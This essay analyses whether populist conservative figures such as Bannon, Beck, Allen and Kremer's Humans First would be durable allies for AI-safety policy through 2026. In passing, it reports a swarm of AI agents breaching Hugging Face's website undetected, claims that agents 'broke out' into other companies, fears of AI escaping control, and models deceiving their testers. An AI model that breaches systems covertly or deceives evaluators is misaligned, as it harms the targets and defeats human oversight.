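If AI had a breakthrough without a market crash, the coalition would lose its bubble critics, because highly profitable companies would not need bailouts. Horowitz could still object to subsidies and electricity bills, but his central prediction would have failed. Rickards would be wrong about both market prices and AI's capabilities, and if he followed the evidence, he would have to take the warning of an AI takeover seriously for the first time.

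Job losses might keep other populists involved. West (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee for the AI Now Institute, said that higher prices, lost jobs and instability could come "especially if things go exactly as the industry intends". Those are reasons to tax or regulate AI companies, but not necessarily to stop them from building more powerful AI.

Bannon and Allen would have good reason to stay. Beck would be torn, because a breakthrough would make both the machines and a Chinese lead more frightening. Many of their listeners would also be torn, since those with index funds in their retirement accounts would be profiting from the technology that Bannon wants to stop. A ban on superintelligence at that point could itself cause the crash that Horowitz predicted, because investors would have paid for products that were now illegal.

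## How these commentators have acted on AI policy

Warning listeners about superintelligence costs a radio host very little. It is more telling to look at what these commentators did when there was a provision to kill, a letter to sign or a president to contradict. Four questions help to judge how reliable they would be as allies:

1. Does the position last once the news that prompted it has passed?
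2. Does it survive a cost, such as opposing Trump?
3. Does it address catastrophic risk, or would a remedy for some other grievance satisfy the person?
4. Are the factual claims accurate?

A person can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who spends years and most of his savings fighting a data center because of its noise has kept his position for a long time and at his own expense, and his complaint is surely accurate. But he would stop if the company moved the data center to the next county, even though the AI would be just as powerful there.

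### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but said afterward that she would have voted no if she had known about the provision.

According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Ted Cruz, who wanted the moratorium, worked out a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut it to five years and added some exemptions. Steve Bannon was among the opponents who complained angrily to Blackburn, and he told the Wall Street Journal that night that "tech bros" couldn't be left unregulated for ten years. The compromise collapsed, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strike the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate agreed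 99 to 1.

That total exaggerates how many senators cared. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, recalled that at about one in the morning everyone realized the moratorium didn't have the votes. After that, senators had little reason to vote for it. Bannon didn't defeat the moratorium alone, since Josh Hawley and two other Republicans had already rebelled, but he helped frighten off a senator whose deal might have saved it.

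Hardly any of the conservatives who opposed the moratorium did so because of catastrophic risk. Greene objected that it violated states' rights. In a letter, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up the states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, didn't want to lose a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed. Even Bannon complained that tech bros would escape regulation, a complaint that could fairly be made about a social media company too.

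The cost was fairly low too. The rebels could oppose one provision and still support the president's bill, as the governors said they did.

### Beck's petition and Bannon's trap

Glenn Beck addressed catastrophic risk much more directly that October, when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition to stop the race to build superintelligent machines. The stated goal in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, his interview with Max Tegmark, was to get both the United States and China to stop. According to Beck's program, the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed.

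By the following June, Beck had weakened his position by defending data centers on the ground that the alternative was a future under Chinese AI. People use the same argument to justify the race that the petition was meant to end. Beck could coherently reply that he wants both countries to stop and wants America ahead until they do, but most people who are racing would say the same.

Bannon, who had also signed the October statement, was more consistent. In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve by executive order some of what the Senate had refused him. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". Also that December, AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025) relayed an Axios report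 that Bannon had warned that a fast and lightly regulated expansion of AI would unite left and right against the president.

Bannon was openly disagreeing with Trump. Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* quotes ABC News as saying that he had railed against unchecked AI "for years", when few others on the right did. But Bannon presented his warning as a friend's advice on how to save Trump's presidency, and the main fear in that report was for working-class jobs.

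*War Room* tends to portray rival advisers as fighting over Trump, so that listeners can oppose his AI policy without opposing him. In January 2026 Bannon interviewed Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) reports that Mitchell counted four coalitions competing for the president's attention, three of them united against the one led by Marc Andreessen.

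Bannon's War Room discussed preemption again on 20 March in *Episode 5233* (2026), after the White House produced a framework that favored federal rules over state ones. The episode discussed a conflict with child-safety advocates, who wanted to hold companies accountable instead of leaving the duty of care to parents. That dispute is serious, but a law could settle it without making a takeover less likely.

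### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 political and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans, and the organizers kept the guest list secret. The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out on 4 March. *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), from Intelligibberish, a small site that isn't the best authority, counts more than 40 organizations and 90 individuals among the signers. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) names Bannon alongside a teachers' union, an association of Christian leaders and a group of progressive Democrats.

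The signers called for an outright ban on developing superintelligence and for criminal accountability for AI companies. The ban wasn't a new demand for Bannon, since the October statement had also called for one. But it went well beyond his position in the moratorium fight, when he had defended states' right to make whatever rules they chose.

Signing a declaration takes little effort, though, and this one made several demands. Curi mentions protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. A union leader and a pastor might sign for different demands, and either might be willing to trade away the ban on superintelligence.

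### What War Room said about hacking

Bannon's *War Room* was also becoming more specific about the danger. In *Episode 5284*, Joe Allen said that Anthropic had "created the ultimate cyber weapon, at least where we stand right now". He then described it as a "non-human mind" that could hack as well as the best humans. The first description is hyperbole with a sensible qualification, but security researchers could test the second.

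Bannon added, "It taught itself how to do this." This is partly right, but Anthropic chose how to train the model, and a listener could easily think it learned without human direction.

On another War Room broadcast, Bannon said twice that AI could take down a bank the size of JPMorgan or Wells Fargo "in seconds". Shepard and Birnbaum report that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together to breach the company's website and went undetected during the breach. That is alarming, but much less severe than destroying a major bank in seconds.

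Allen's account was closer to the facts. Smith reports that in his September debate in Dallas, Allen said AI agents have "already broken out and invaded other companies." Apart from the talk of immigrants around it, that reasonably describes what happened to Hugging Face.

### Humans First

Allen helped found the campaign group Humans First. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest history of the group. In 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and he says they began discussing the group that summer. Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money to get started.

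Humans First went public as a nonpartisan group with a left coalition and a right coalition. By mid-March it had held nine town halls. Spitfire News attended one in a Manhattan church, where the organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their big investors. The organizers also told the audience that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

In April the group became purely conservative, with Amy Kremer as its chair. Kremer, an early Tea Party organizer, had helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. She told the Washington Examiner that the nonpartisan version was "a great idea" in theory but that the left and right operate completely differently.

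Allen left the group over the split, within a few months of giving up his job at *War Room* to start it. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream" but that he had never been "too shy about hitting the pipe." None of the other commentators in this dispute has shown as clearly that he will make sacrifices for his position.

But Allen is a poor fit for the test about catastrophic risk. According to Transformer, the warnings of collective ruin never convinced him, but he thought they were a good enough basis for a social movement even if they were exaggerated. He was also agnostic in his 2024 essay, so this isn't a change of mind. His religious objection to AI is plainly sincere. He told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could attempt. Still, advocates may hear Allen quote AI developers on extinction,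 and he doesn't fully believe them.

The group's most relevant act was its letter to Trump in May, which more than 60 of his allies signed. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they wanted the government to treat the most powerful AI systems as seriously as nuclear systems and aviation. They said these systems "can now, or soon will be able to" help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. "The letter lays out [that] we must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon said.

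The approval requirement was the difficult part, since even officials who liked testing had backed away from letting Washington decide which models a company could release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signers wanted Trump to impose the requirement by executive order. That same week, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), he pulled out of signing an AI order that many in Washington had considered settled.

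Humans First's street protests have mostly opposed data centers. In July it held a national day of protest. Transformer reported that hardly any of the more than 30 people at the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, knew more about the group than its name. A local organizer, Renee Spaziani, learned that day that Kremer had helped to organize the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said. By September the group was launching a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. Humans First has asked for something that bears directly on catastrophic risk, but many of the people who attend its protests would be content if CoreWeave built its data center somewhere else.

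### The charge that effective altruists built it

Conservative critics say that Humans First is a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of doing good achieve the most. Many of its members regard AI as a grave danger. The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By early 2024 it had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.) The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, argues that the movement hires Republican lobbyists to make its program look bipartisan, according to the Washington Examiner.

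Kremer's denials are only partly convincing, because the critics are right about where Humans First came from. She told the Examiner that Moskovitz hadn't given the center money for several years, that Humans First had taken none from him, and that it was already independent when she arrived. But she joined around the start of 2026, when the center's staff were incorporating the group. She later told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the center's loan, and she wouldn't say how large the loan was.

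Some of their other evidence is weak. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, gives a lot of weight to the group's use of Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. This is awkward for Kremer, but it is roughly what one would expect of a group that had a left wing until April. Berrien also says the group retreated from its "America First" branding by calling itself nonpartisan. He seems to have the order backwards, since the nonpartisan description came first. Logan Dobson, a consultant, claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated.

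Several of the critics have interests of their own. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The fund was part of an industry effort to oppose AI skeptics in the midterms, which began with $200 million pledged for two such funds. Anyone who discounts Kremer's views because of a safety group's money should discount Leamer's about as much because of the industry's.

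The dates are also evidence against the larger charge that effective altruists manufactured the populist revolt. Bannon was pressing Blackburn in the summer of 2025, about half a year before Humans First was incorporated. The center gave people who already disliked AI companies an organization. It may also have changed what they asked for, since mandatory approval of frontier models is a demand typical of the AI safety movement, and an official of the Future of Life Institute signed the May letter alongside Bannon.

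### September 2026

The hardest test of Bannon's willingness to oppose Trump came in September. Over the weekend of the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay promising to rein in his company's most advanced work and asking for regulation. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. On Monday the 14th, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity "a hoax" and rejected new federal guardrails, citing the economy and the race with China.

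On Tuesday Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington right after Bernie Sanders, who had called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" and warned that AI smarter than people would escape human control. Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", according to Shepard and Birnbaum. His endorsement came a day after Trump had called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax.

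In Washington he repeated a phrase from the National Conservatism Conference a year earlier, where he had told the audience that with AI they were looking into "a bottomless pit". This time he used it to argue that Trump should take executive action, because legislation would be complicated and slow. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law.

Bannon had a point about speed, because Congress was about to recess until after the November elections and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said only that AI guardrails would "potentially" be needed. Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying, "We will lose the race."

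But an executive order depends on the president, and Trump had refused the day before. A later president could also easily reverse any order Bannon persuaded Trump to sign, just as the White House boasts that Trump eliminated Joe Biden's AI policies immediately upon returning to office.

The request also spared Bannon from criticizing Trump. That week the AI executives had, at least in words, accepted a slowdown and some regulation, while the president had rejected both. Yet Bannon accused the executives of exploiting the crisis and asked the president for help. He said of Trump only that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion". Bannon kept his position despite disagreeing with Trump, but he limited the conflict as much as he could.

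His second condition, Curi reports, was to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Kremer had been more impatient with talk of China in April, when she complained in *Episode 5289* (2026) of Bannon's War Room that whenever anyone brings up AI, "everybody says but we have to beat China."

Other conservative outlets went the opposite way that month. On the 13th, the populist blog The Last Refuge published *Barack Obama Tells Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to Organize the AI Control* (Sundance, 2026), which compared a future AI bill to the "communist" takeover of healthcare. Sundance argues that a few giant companies want regulation because they will write the rules and use them to shut out competitors, and that talk of safety is cover for this. The source is an unnamed chief executive, but the worry is plausible, since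 Anthropic can more easily afford a government approval process than a small rival can.

Bannon and Sundance both distrust Silicon Valley, but this leads Bannon to demand government approval of AI models and Sundance to treat such demands as a plot. That is worrying for safety advocates who assume that hostility to tech billionaires will turn into support for regulation.

*Trump Unveils ‘AI Force,’ Rightly Slams 'Radical Left Dumocrat' Hoaxes* (Clark, 2026), published at RedState, took the president's side. Around the same time, Blaze Media (2026) complained that AI models lean left but argued that "More government isn't the answer", partly because the next Democratic president could use any federal guidance about bias to target conservatives.

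Trump had also blamed Democrats for the wider backlash. In *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, Stan (2026) responded with a poll in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centers. The poll shows that Democrats aren't the only ones who object, though it doesn't show that those Republicans fear extinction. It also suggests that Bannon's stance hurts him less with his audience than with the White House.

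### After the task force

On 4 October, less than three weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. For people who had wanted executive action, this was either a first concession or an attempt to appear active.

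It isn't clear whether *War Room* or Blaze Media changed emphasis after that, or after AI shares fell and AI systems settled old mathematical problems in November. Hot Air and WorldNetDaily both published on AI that month, but neither is a good guide to Bannon's or Beck's views.

Those events make a useful test because commentators with different priorities would have reacted to them differently. A host who follows Trump would have become calmer about AI once the task force existed. One who cares mainly about the bubble would have turned to bailouts after 5 November and paid little attention to the proofs. One worried mainly about a takeover should have found the proofs the most important news of the season, since they were evidence that machines were getting better at hard reasoning while investors were losing money.

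### Whether allies need the same reasons

Some safety advocates fear that these allies will drift. If the complaint is that chatbots are "woke", a company can satisfy it by building a conservative chatbot, without making anyone safer. Blaze Media's article on bias shows that the complaint is real. If loyalty to Trump is the stronger motive, one enthusiastic speech from him about AI could draw away much of the coalition. Bannon's conduct in September is evidence against this, but he is one man with his own show, and most of his listeners haven't had to choose between Trump and their concerns about AI.

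They also worry about credibility. Kremer was a leading denier of the 2020 election result and one of the first to promote the theory that Barack Obama was born abroad. A senator who knows this may doubt what she says about bioweapons, even when it is correct. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and recommended her to the Center for AI Safety, valued her ability to mobilize people. "She's a woman of action, she inspires others to take action," he told Transformer. That ability is a good reason to have her organize rallies, but a weaker reason to make her chair of a group that also writes to the president about frontier models.

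On the left, Spitfire News made the more practical objection that Democrats may supply votes for a federal AI law, but Trump's officials would carry it out, and Republicans such as Ron DeSantis might enforce the state versions. At the Manhattan town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand to say they feared mass surveillance. The organizers were backing a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots. The bill would probably make adults prove their age with government identification. Alexander McCoy, who then led the group's left coalition, replied that fighting the big AI companies had given him "weird bedfellows", people he agreed with on practically nothing else.

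The better version of his reply is that members of a coalition have to agree on a measure, but not on their reasons for supporting it. The moratorium fight supports this. Governors who wanted American AI dominance opposed the same provision as Bernie Sanders, who later called for a pause in AI development. The provision failed without anyone first having to persuade Greene about superintelligence.

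That was an unusually easy case, because blocking a provision only requires voting against it. About five months later, Trump pursued the same goal by executive order, on which the 99 senators had no vote. Creating new regulation is harder, because someone has to write the rules. If Congress required the testing that Humans First asked for, parents would want examiners to look for chatbots that encourage suicide, and safety advocates would want them to look for models that deceive their testers. An understaffed agency might do only the first, and that could satisfy most of the coalition. Advocates can therefore work with Kremer even if she doesn't share their reasons, but they need to get the tests for deception written into the bill before her supporters have what they want.
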